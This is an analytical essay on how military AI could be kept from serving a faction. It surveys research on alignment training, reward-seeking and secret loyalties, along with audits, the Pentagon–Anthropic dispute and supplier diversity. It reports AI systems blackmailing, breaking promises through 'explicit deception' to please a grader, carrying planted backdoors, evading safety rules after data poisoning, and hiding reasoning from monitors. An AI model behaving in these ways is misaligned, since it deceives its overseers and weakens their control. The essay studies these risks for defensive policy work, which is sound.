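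Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

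Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes several methods that failed as well as those that worked. Kutasov and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that Claude would do serious harm on its own initiative in some situations. Their main tests did not involve military orders.

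They found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Party armies have a similar problem, because an officer can know the party's doctrine thoroughly without believing it. But what a model says about itself is not necessarily its real opinion, since it may just be another habit of speech that training had not reached.

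Comparisons with soldiers cannot go much further. East German officers may have been passive in 1989 because they failed to apply their training to a new situation, or because they did not believe what they had been taught. Anthropic could train copies of one model on different texts and measure the difference, but an army cannot make that comparison with a single recruit. The finding that reasons carry over better than examples might hold for soldiers too, but the historical evidence on indoctrination doesn't test it.

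### Training a model to guard its principal's interests

*Teaching Claude Why* is about general good conduct. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied loyalty to a particular principal, though in business and everyday dealings rather than in armies. It defines a loyal agent as one that keeps its principal's exploitable secrets from outsiders and does not let outsiders manipulate its decisions. Existing models often failed at both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed its client's budget while negotiating a rental, and in other tests it changed its financial advice after reading invented endorsements.

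To train models to keep secrets, they had a second model play the other side and try to work out private facts from each reply. A reply earned the reward

*R* = *U* − 0.5 × *L*

where *U* is how far it advanced the principal's task and *L* is the share of the secrets that the other side could recover, with serious secrets counting for more. Both run from 0 to 1. A reply that fully advances the task but gives away every secret earns 0.5. One that advances it two-thirds of the way and gives away nothing earns 0.67. Saying nothing useful earns nothing, so the model cannot do well by refusing to talk.

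The training reduced leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. Separate training against manipulation raised the share of right decisions by up to 29 points. Most of this evidence comes from new cases of the same kinds the models had trained on. One small trained model also did better than a larger model on another team's loyalty test, which is some sign that the skill carries over.

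A military planning assistant would need both abilities, since enemies will question it and feed it false reports. But Huang and colleagues' definition counts a decision as sound if it rests on evidence the principal has authorised, whether or not outsiders' claims are true. An assistant trained to ignore unauthorised evidence might therefore dismiss a true report that its commander had just joined a coup, as Lieutenant Onoda dismissed newspaper reports that the war had ended.

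Huang and colleagues assume a legitimate principal and put legal and safety duties above loyalty. But the reward depends only on how well the model does the task and protects the secrets, so the same training could presumably teach a model to protect a plotter's plans as carefully as a lawful commander's.

### Performing for the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that its grader, an automated process, scores highly. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims to do what the developer wants will behave the same as one that aims only for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. It is the closest experimental parallel to the problem of distinguishing a loyal officer from one who acts loyal for the inspector.

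Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how an AI behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

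Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would instead have broken its promise more often in the right-hand column. The late version sided with the grader much more strongly than the early one. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

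The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions from the same training run on 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, models increasingly chose the grader's style over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two of the other parties. This suggests that the later versions were more responsive to the grader, not simply better at learning from documents.

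Models that are told directly what a grader wants often recognise the statement as a test. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. An officer who suspects that a plot is a trap reports it for much the same reason. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the belief about the grader into the models beforehand, which avoids some of this difficulty, though more capable models may learn to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

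The model may not share the officer's motives. An officer who pretends to be loyal is usually hiding some other aim, even if he only wants to be left alone. A model that seeks reward may have no other aim to hide. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, and they cannot tell from their experiment which kind they had. The model was also much more open than an officer would be. In one transcript that they selected, the late version wrote that its plan was "explicit deception" and then carried it out.

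An officer may misrepresent his preferences because he fears inspection, but he usually held them before the inspector came. The model seems to have learned to care about inspectors from the inspection itself. More of the same training may not fix this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same reward as one with good intentions.

The experiment covers mostly short programming tasks and one training run of one model, which lacked the safety training a released model would receive. The documents may also have changed the models in other ways. Even so, the experiment suggests a specific danger in a military system, though it did not test for it. If a model obeys the law because it believes its grader rewards lawful behaviour, a plotter might win it over by convincing it that he now controls the grading. This would resemble the radio-station bluff that human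 plotters use.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

The unwanted behaviour described so far has been an accident of training. With a secret loyalty, someone deliberately makes a model tend to advance a particular actor's interests, without telling the people who use or inspect the model.

In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish secret loyalty from two simpler kinds of tampering. A biased model leans the same way in most of its work. For example, an intelligence assistant might describe one government too favourably. Ordinary testing should reveal this, because the bias shows in everyday answers. A backdoor is a fixed response to a fixed trigger. For example, an autonomous weapon might work normally except that it never engages vehicles with a certain marking. A model with a fully developed secret loyalty needs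 no particular trigger, because it judges for itself when and how it could help its hidden principal.

Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the trigger may never come up. If a model misbehaves in one situation in a million, ten thousand random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. A secret loyalty may affect more situations, but a capable model could behave well whenever it suspected a test.

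Banerjee and Aarne list foreign states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents as possible culprits. They thought current models could not yet scheme persistently for someone else, though future ones might. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, point out that researchers have already built limited versions of secretly loyal models that audits based on questioning failed to detect. The two accounts don't really conflict, because a loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances requires much less capability than persistent scheming.

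Kwon and colleagues also mention a released model, Grok 4, which in July 2025 regularly looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the head of its developer, xAI, before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called the behaviour unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, but users could not have told from the answers alone whether it was intended.

### What can auditors find?

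An audit is a structured search for hidden aims in a model. Auditors can question the model, examine its training data or study its internal workings, and what they find depends heavily on which of these they are allowed to do.

In an early experiment from March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The aim was to please the automated systems that score models, so it was closer to Højmark's subject than to loyalty to a person. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter, describes one successful team that had the training data and unrestricted use of the model, but not the main tool for studying its internals. That team got the model to reveal its aim by starting the model's answer with words that sounded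 like private planning.

The researchers then compared eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the aim. The techniques that worked best were searching the training data and examining the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can separate and label. But keyword searches of the data helped only people who already knew what to look for.

Later work on loyalty to a person had similar results. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning the model revealed nothing until auditors knew whom it served, and rarely revealed much even then. Checking the training data, however, did turn up the harmful examples.

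A model's training data gives auditors evidence that no ruler has about his officers, comparable to a record of everything an officer had ever read. But the amount of data is enormous, and a very small quantity of harmful text can alter a model. Random samples will probably miss it, so auditors need automated filters that scan all the data. Banerjee and Aarne also want records of where each part of the data came from, so that auditors can concentrate on doubtful sources.

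Reading a model's internals is becoming more important because its written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Internal monitoring can catch some of what the text leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, although neither its instructions nor its own words mentioned one.

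Such signs are easy to misread. Any model trained on a wide range of text will have internal features that respond to a president's name, just as any officer knows who the president is. To establish that the model is loyal, auditors would have to show that the feature changes its behaviour in the president's favour. A 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* similarly describes a newer tool for reading internals as useful in pre-release audits for generating hypotheses, which auditors then have to confirm by other means.

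Auditing a model for hidden loyalties is at least more promising than the Hefei loyalty machine, because AI researchers can test an audit on models they have given hidden aims. But these models may be easier or harder to catch than one made by a hostile government.

Kwon and colleagues think a secret loyalty is easier to look for than misbehaviour in general because it has a particular beneficiary. Auditors can present the same case many times and change only the name of the person who would gain. For example, they could ask a military model to assess an order to surround a parliament, with the president behind it in one version and an opposition leader in another. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations, 20 times each, would take 200,000 runs. That is practical, but the method finds nothing if the list omits the actual beneficiary or if the loyalty doesn't show in any of the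 situations.

Banerjee and Aarne consider all the available defences seriously underdeveloped. Besides auditing data and models, they recommend securing the systems developers use to build models, and monitoring models in use in case an audit misses something. They also want logs that nobody can alter. Without them, an insider who planted a loyalty could remove the evidence from the training records before an audit.

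## Whom should military AI obey?

Before an audit can show whether a model serves someone it shouldn't, somebody has to decide whom it should serve. The main candidates are the immediate commander, the head of state, a ruling party, the law and the developer's own model specification. As with human soldiers, most orders are consistent with all five.

Suppose a president declares an emergency by decree at eleven at night, saying that armed infiltrators are heading for the legislature. Legislators are on their way there to vote the decree down. An AI system directs patrol vehicles and drones, and an officer tells it to seal the building by midnight and let nobody in. No court has yet ruled on whether the decree is legal.

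| Whom the system obeys | What it does with the order |
|---|---|
| The immediate commander | Seals the building, unless the officer has second thoughts |
| The head of state | Seals the building, even if the officer objects |
| A ruling party | Does what the party's leaders want, if they agree |
| The law | Has to judge the decree before any court does |
| The developer's specification | Depends on what the developer wrote before the crisis |

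### Commanders, presidents and parties

Military AI could obey its immediate commander, as soldiers already do. One identifiable officer would answer for each order, and that officer can see things that headquarters cannot. The rule would preserve refusals like Colonel Cho's in Seoul, since he could have stopped a column of robots short of the bridge as he stopped his reinforcements. But a colonel who wanted to join a coup would no longer have to persuade his soldiers. Plotters would still need many colonels if each controlled only a few machines, but that may not last, because much of the saving from automation comes from letting one person direct more of them.

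If all the machines obeyed the president, the president could stop the rebellious colonel. In a democracy, voters have also chosen the president, but not the officers or the engineers. In the example, however, the danger comes from the president. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that even a perfectly aligned AI is catastrophic if it loyally serves someone staging a coup. Defenders of presidential control can answer that legislatures impeach presidents and courts overrule them, but a president could prevent impeachment by using the machines to keep legislators out of the building.

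A party can outlast a bad leader and even remove him, as the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev. A machine loyal to the party could require several party leaders to confirm an order. But it would also keep the party in power after voters had rejected it. China's leaders would not see this as a fault, since they think the army exists to uphold the party's rule. Even on their terms, the arrangement fails when the leaders split, because the machine then has to decide whose orders count as the party's. The machine would also fail to protect the legislature. In 1989 party leaders feared that the National People's Congress might escape their control, and a machine loyal to the party would presumably have sealed off the Congress.

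### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve their principals only within the law. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, so the proposal suits a system that plans an operation better than it suits a simple drone.

The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, such people keep their own duty to obey the law, so an accountant who falsifies the books on his employer's instructions is still guilty of fraud. Without that duty, employers could profit from crimes while others suffered the harm. Courts can't imprison a machine, so an employer who replaced the accountant with software would escape this check unless the software refused illegal instructions. O'Keefe and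 Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them government power.

O'Keefe and his co-authors want AI systems to follow a broad set of laws that includes core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the idea, its author said that following every law would be hard and unnecessary. A critic replied that if a law is obviously good in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This may be true of an AI that serves people in general, but it doesn't apply to one that serves a president who wants the legislature closed.

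Other laws are poorly suited to machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. Much of the law also depends on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. And a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law before giving the order.

It is also unclear who would interpret the law. If the government's lawyers have the last word, a law-following system would in effect obey the president. If the system has to wait for a court, it may wait for months, as South Koreans did for the Constitutional Court's ruling on Yoon. The remaining option is for the system to predict how a court would rule. A capable model could read the constitution and the case law in seconds, which no soldier in Seoul could do on the night Yoon declared martial law. But Yoon's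 decree was defective partly because he had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate, and a model directing vehicles outside the legislature would probably have no information about what had happened in the cabinet room.

Forethought lists the choice of laws and the way a system should judge legality among the proposal's open questions. The right behaviour under uncertainty probably depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the chance that an order is illegal, *H* the harm of obeying it if it is, and *D* the harm of refusing it if it is legal. The system should refuse when

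*p* > *D*/(*H* + *D*)

If an unlawful cordon keeps legislators from voting, the damage may be permanent, whereas wrongly refusing to form a lawful one might only delay it until human soldiers arrive. If wrongful obedience would be 20 times as harmful as wrongful refusal, the system should refuse when it estimates more than about a 5 per cent chance that the order is illegal. If gunmen really are on their way and the two errors would be equally harmful, it should refuse only above 50 per cent. The president therefore has a strong incentive to claim that gunmen are coming, because the claim makes the system more likely to obey.

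A low threshold could also let an enemy paralyse an army, since forged news of a court ruling might create enough doubt to stop the machines. The system could sometimes avoid the choice by doing only the part of the order that is lawful on either view, such as guarding the doors against armed intruders while letting legislators through. This would still be disobedience if the officer wanted to stop the vote.

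### A guardian nobody elected

Critics fear that soldiers who interpret the constitution for themselves will end up deciding who governs, as Turkey's army did. The objection is stronger against machines. An officer is at least a citizen who can explain himself in court and go to prison. A model's judgement comes from a company's training, and every copy may reach the same wrong conclusion at once.

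A weaker rule would let the system only decline to act. It could not arrest the president, fight other troops or take charge of the building. Forethought suggests a similar minimum, that AI systems in government should not help to undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this is hard to assess. The rule resembles the passive refusal that Parsons defends for soldiers. It rules out a coup by the machines, and a mistaken refusal does less harm if people can still carry out the order.

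That last condition may not hold for long. If machines make up a fifth of the forces in the capital and decline to act, the president can send the other four-fifths, but if they make up nine-tenths, their refusal amounts to a veto. A largely automated army that stood aside by mistake could leave a legitimate government defenceless.

Declining can also be drastic, as when a system stops running air defences or guarding the president's residence. The weaker rule therefore suits new tasks, such as sealing a building, better than protective work already under way. It still looks safer than having a machine enforce the constitution, because people can more often correct the mistakes it leads to.

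### What the developer wrote

A developer writes its model specification before a crisis, when it has no stake in the dispute. If it publishes the specification, citizens can read how the model is supposed to behave. Under Claude's constitution, for example, the model should not be one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power needs. A developer may also know better than a general where its model tends to fail.

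The objection is that this lets a private company limit what an elected government may do with its army, and change those limits whenever it likes. The usual reply is that a company controls only what it sells, and the government can buy elsewhere. That reply is less convincing if only a few companies make the best models. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the question in public and in two courts.

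### The Pentagon against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, most of which is undisputed.

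On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable but other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use. Judge Rita Lin later remarked that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

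Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

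The Pentagon argues that elected authority and the law, not a supplier, should set an army's limits. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post included in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026) that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". It would also be hard for a commander to plan an attack that depended on a call to a supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to make such a call, in real time, to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a vendor who reserves control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

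The word "lawful" is the weak point, because the Pentagon's own officials decide whether an order is lawful when it is issued, and courts might not review it until much later. In the example of the legislature, those officials would already have accepted the president's decree.

Anthropic had a different argument for each limit. Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which its manufacturer is well placed to judge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* provides some outside evidence for caution, citing simulations from 2025 in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, though those models are now old. On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He may well be right, but legislators normally decide what the law should forbid.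 Anthropic could answer that it was only declining to sell something. Amodei said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under two different supply chain laws. On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The rulings may differ partly because the law in the California case concerns sabotage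 by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person".

The judges also stressed different kinds of limit. Judge Lin emphasised that the limits on the Pentagon's use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Such a limit does not make the model refuse anything. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which it said had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California court describes one incident in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

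If the Washington ruling stands, suppliers may hesitate to train a military model to refuse any order, even one to seal a legislature, unless the Pentagon has agreed to that refusal. The government could still ask for a model that follows the law, but a president planning a self-coup would be unlikely to.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings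 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In September, with the case unresolved, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI accepted the kind of clause that Anthropic had refused. Its contract, as quoted in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI still lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, it supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own software to detect breaches.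 In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater", but as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

On paper, OpenAI has more control over a working system than Anthropic had, but it is less clear who would win if OpenAI's software blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) raises the further problem that the law may change during the contract. This matters because, as Forethought notes, only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. If "lawful" means lawful on the day of use, the contract's limit changes whenever the policy does.

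The bitter dispute was mostly about other dangers. Neither company's limits clearly cover the order to seal the legislature, because an officer gives it and the machines can carry it out without killing anyone or spying on the public.

### China's laboratory commander

In China's view, human commanders should make the decisions, under the party's command. Lim's counts show that the army's newspaper regularly tells officers that the commander has the final say over AI. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), a short commentary on a strategy text from China's National Defence University, adds that the text treats AI as a way to speed up decisions at the top instead of delegating them. Mayer infers that developers may have to build political reliability into a system's training data or outputs.

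Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* reports that in 2024 researchers at a college of the same university gave an AI system supreme authority over all branches of the army in computer war games. They modelled it on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws, and kept it strictly inside the laboratory. Chen links this confinement to the rule that the party commands the gun, under which only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the army.

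The link is plausible, but researchers anywhere would test such a system in simulations first, so its confinement to them is weak evidence of the party's fears. Chen also writes that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire. Giving these machines more freedom than the simulated system would make sense for a party worried about coups, because a machine that can move an army is a greater threat to it than one that can pick its own target.

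A rule that military AI must have a human commander does not settle whom the AI should serve, because that commander could be a general planning a coup. The rule does keep decisions with people whom commissars can watch and the party can arrest. But it would not protect a legislature from the party, since an order from the Central Military Commission to seal the legislature's building would satisfy the rule.

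## Which safeguards keep military AI from serving a faction?

A country could require its military AI to obey the law and still lose control of it to a president, a general or an engineer. Most proposed safeguards against this resemble older methods of coup-proofing. Those methods protected whoever was in power, but a democracy's safeguards must also work against its leader, who often appoints the people running them.

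### Several suppliers

Forethought wants armies to buy autonomous weapons from several manufacturers, and those manufacturers to use AI from several developers, so that nobody could subvert the whole force through one company. Rulers have similarly kept a second armed force alongside the army, which made coups less likely to succeed but did not make attempts rarer.

Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of employing someone who plants a secret loyalty in its model. With one supplier, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole force has a secret loyalty. With three suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least two-thirds of the force has secret loyalties falls to 0.7 per cent, but the chance that at least a third does rises to 14 per cent. A third of the force could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, so having several suppliers helps only if the loyal machines, or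 people, stop the disloyal ones.

This calculation also assumes that the models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

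*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Some correlation would appear among any forecasters, because an event nobody expected makes them all wrong at once. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one compares.

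*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models by compressing it in pairs, since texts with shared patterns shrink to a smaller file when compressed together. After correction for chance agreement, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much correlated failure on ten benchmarks as the most similar pairs, though still more than chance would produce. An army could therefore choose suppliers partly by how differently their models behave. Even imperfect variety is probably better than none. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model in a simulated prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

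These studies measure mistakes, not loyalty. Shared mistakes would matter if every supplier's model accepted the same forged decree. Secret loyalties are probably more independent across suppliers, because an insider at one company cannot tamper with another company's model. But someone who poisons public text might reach several companies' models at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 trained on it, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. They also cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

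Forethought suggests that models from different developers could monitor one another. Human guards resist a coup partly because they expect the new rulers to disband them, but machines would resist only if developers had trained them to. With such training, machines from different suppliers might start shooting at each other if one supplier's model classified an emergency decree as lawful and another's classified it as unlawful. Sudan shows how long a war between two evenly matched forces can last. It seems safer to use rival models to raise the alarm and leave the decision to use force to people.

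### Removing a supplier

If a model turns out to be disloyal, the army has to replace or retrain it, which is the nearest equivalent of a purge. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 gives some idea of how disruptive this could be, although nobody had accused the model of serving a faction. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that swapping one model for another takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer.

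According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Palantir had built parts of Maven, its software for analysing military intelligence and choosing targets, with Claude and would have to rebuild them. Some staff delayed the change, while others complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". Stalin's purge also deprived the army of experience, but the Pentagon can reinstate a supplier, and some users were preparing for that.

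A government that can remove a disloyal model can also remove one that refuses illegal orders. Courts have issued conflicting rulings on Anthropic, so it is unclear how far this power goes.

Having several suppliers makes it easier for a government to purge one of them. Sudduth argues that dictators purge when their targets are too weak to retaliate, and a company that supplies one of four interchangeable models is weak in this sense. Using several suppliers therefore protects a government from a disloyal company but also makes a scrupulous company less able to resist the government. Requiring an outside review before the government excludes a supplier would reduce this problem, provided the army could suspend a dangerous model during the review.

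Retraining a model attracts less attention than replacing it, because the supplier stays the same. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from all its parameters, and storing copies in several places. Any change to the model changes its fingerprint, so the check would expose an unauthorised update, but not a loyalty planted before the first fingerprint.

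### To whom do the monitors report?

An army could also have people or other models monitor its AI continuously, as commissars watched commanders. Forethought proposes that American agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records, and that software flag suspicious behaviour to a body such as a special court or a congressional committee. Such logging need not delay any order, and so resembles the Soviet compromise of 1942, which kept the political officers' reports but ended the commissars' veto over orders. But a coup can be over in a night, so a flag is useful only if somebody reads it at once and has the power to intervene.

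AI models may be lenient when they monitor other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Colton thought commissars went easy on commanders because they shared interests, but a model can be lenient without having any interests.

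Commissars could not check the leader they reported to. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a similar gap in the United States. The bodies that could test government models, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, are all in the executive branch. They have a strong incentive to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but none to look for loyalty to the executive itself. Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations have the same limitation, because they rely on the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and other executive bodies.

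The executive also has great power over developers because it awards contracts, licenses chip exports, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. The foundation argues that officials don't need to ask for a biased model, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. It adds that evaluation is "dual-use", since the access that lets officials check a model also lets them influence how it behaves.

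The White House's new arrangements leave this gap open. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company chooses its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. The companies agreed the dates with a task force under the director of national intelligence. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is one of the task force's vice-chairs.

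The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, or in a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would test whether models put the law and the Constitution above any official in the executive branch, and report to Congress. Independent researchers could start testing commercial models immediately, so that shutting them out later would be conspicuous. Developers might welcome this, because they could tell an official who wanted a secret loyalty built into a model that auditors would find it, though how convincing that is would depend on the quality of the audits.

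Secrecy would be the first difficulty. Intelligence agencies resisted GAO audits for decades, and the evaluator would need each model's training data and internals, including those of versions the military had customised with secret data. Testing the commercial version would not show how customisation had changed the military one.

The evaluator might also lack the power to enforce its findings. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of the GAO cannot exercise executive powers, because Congress can remove him. An evaluator in the GAO could presumably report a disloyal model but not order the army to switch it off.

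Congress is not a neutral overseer either. A majority from the president's party might ignore a damaging report, and an opposition majority might exaggerate one. An evaluator with deep access could also press developers to favour its own patrons. The overlapping security agencies in Saddam Hussein's Iraq all reported to him, so they exposed one another's plots but not his abuses. Two evaluators would be more useful if they reported to different branches of government, or if both parties in Congress received every result. Neither evaluator should be able to change the models it tests.

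### Treating models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the government treat AI models much as it treats employees with access to secrets. Insider-risk rules cover anyone who might use authorised access to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", but most of these rules refer to "a person" and so may not cover AI models. Yet the Pentagon now runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users.

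The memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and blocking harmful actions. The rules would specify which behaviour a model would lose access for and require a formal review afterwards. An advantage of this approach is that officials can act on a model's behaviour without having to establish its goals. The human precedent is only partly encouraging, since Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence official, spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001.

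Pistillo and colleagues focus on misaligned models rather than models that serve a faction. Their rules would protect an agency from its AI but would not protect the public from the agency, so a model that obediently helped its commander plan a coup might raise no alarm. Their memo also lists whistleblowing among the behaviours that could make a model an insider risk, whereas Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. A government could reconcile the two by naming an authorised recipient for such alerts, perhaps an inspector general and a congressional committee together. Without an exception for these alerts, insider-risk rules would have the same gap as the Red Army's secret police, who protected the leadership from the army but did not protect anyone from the leadership.

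### How much force may one person command?

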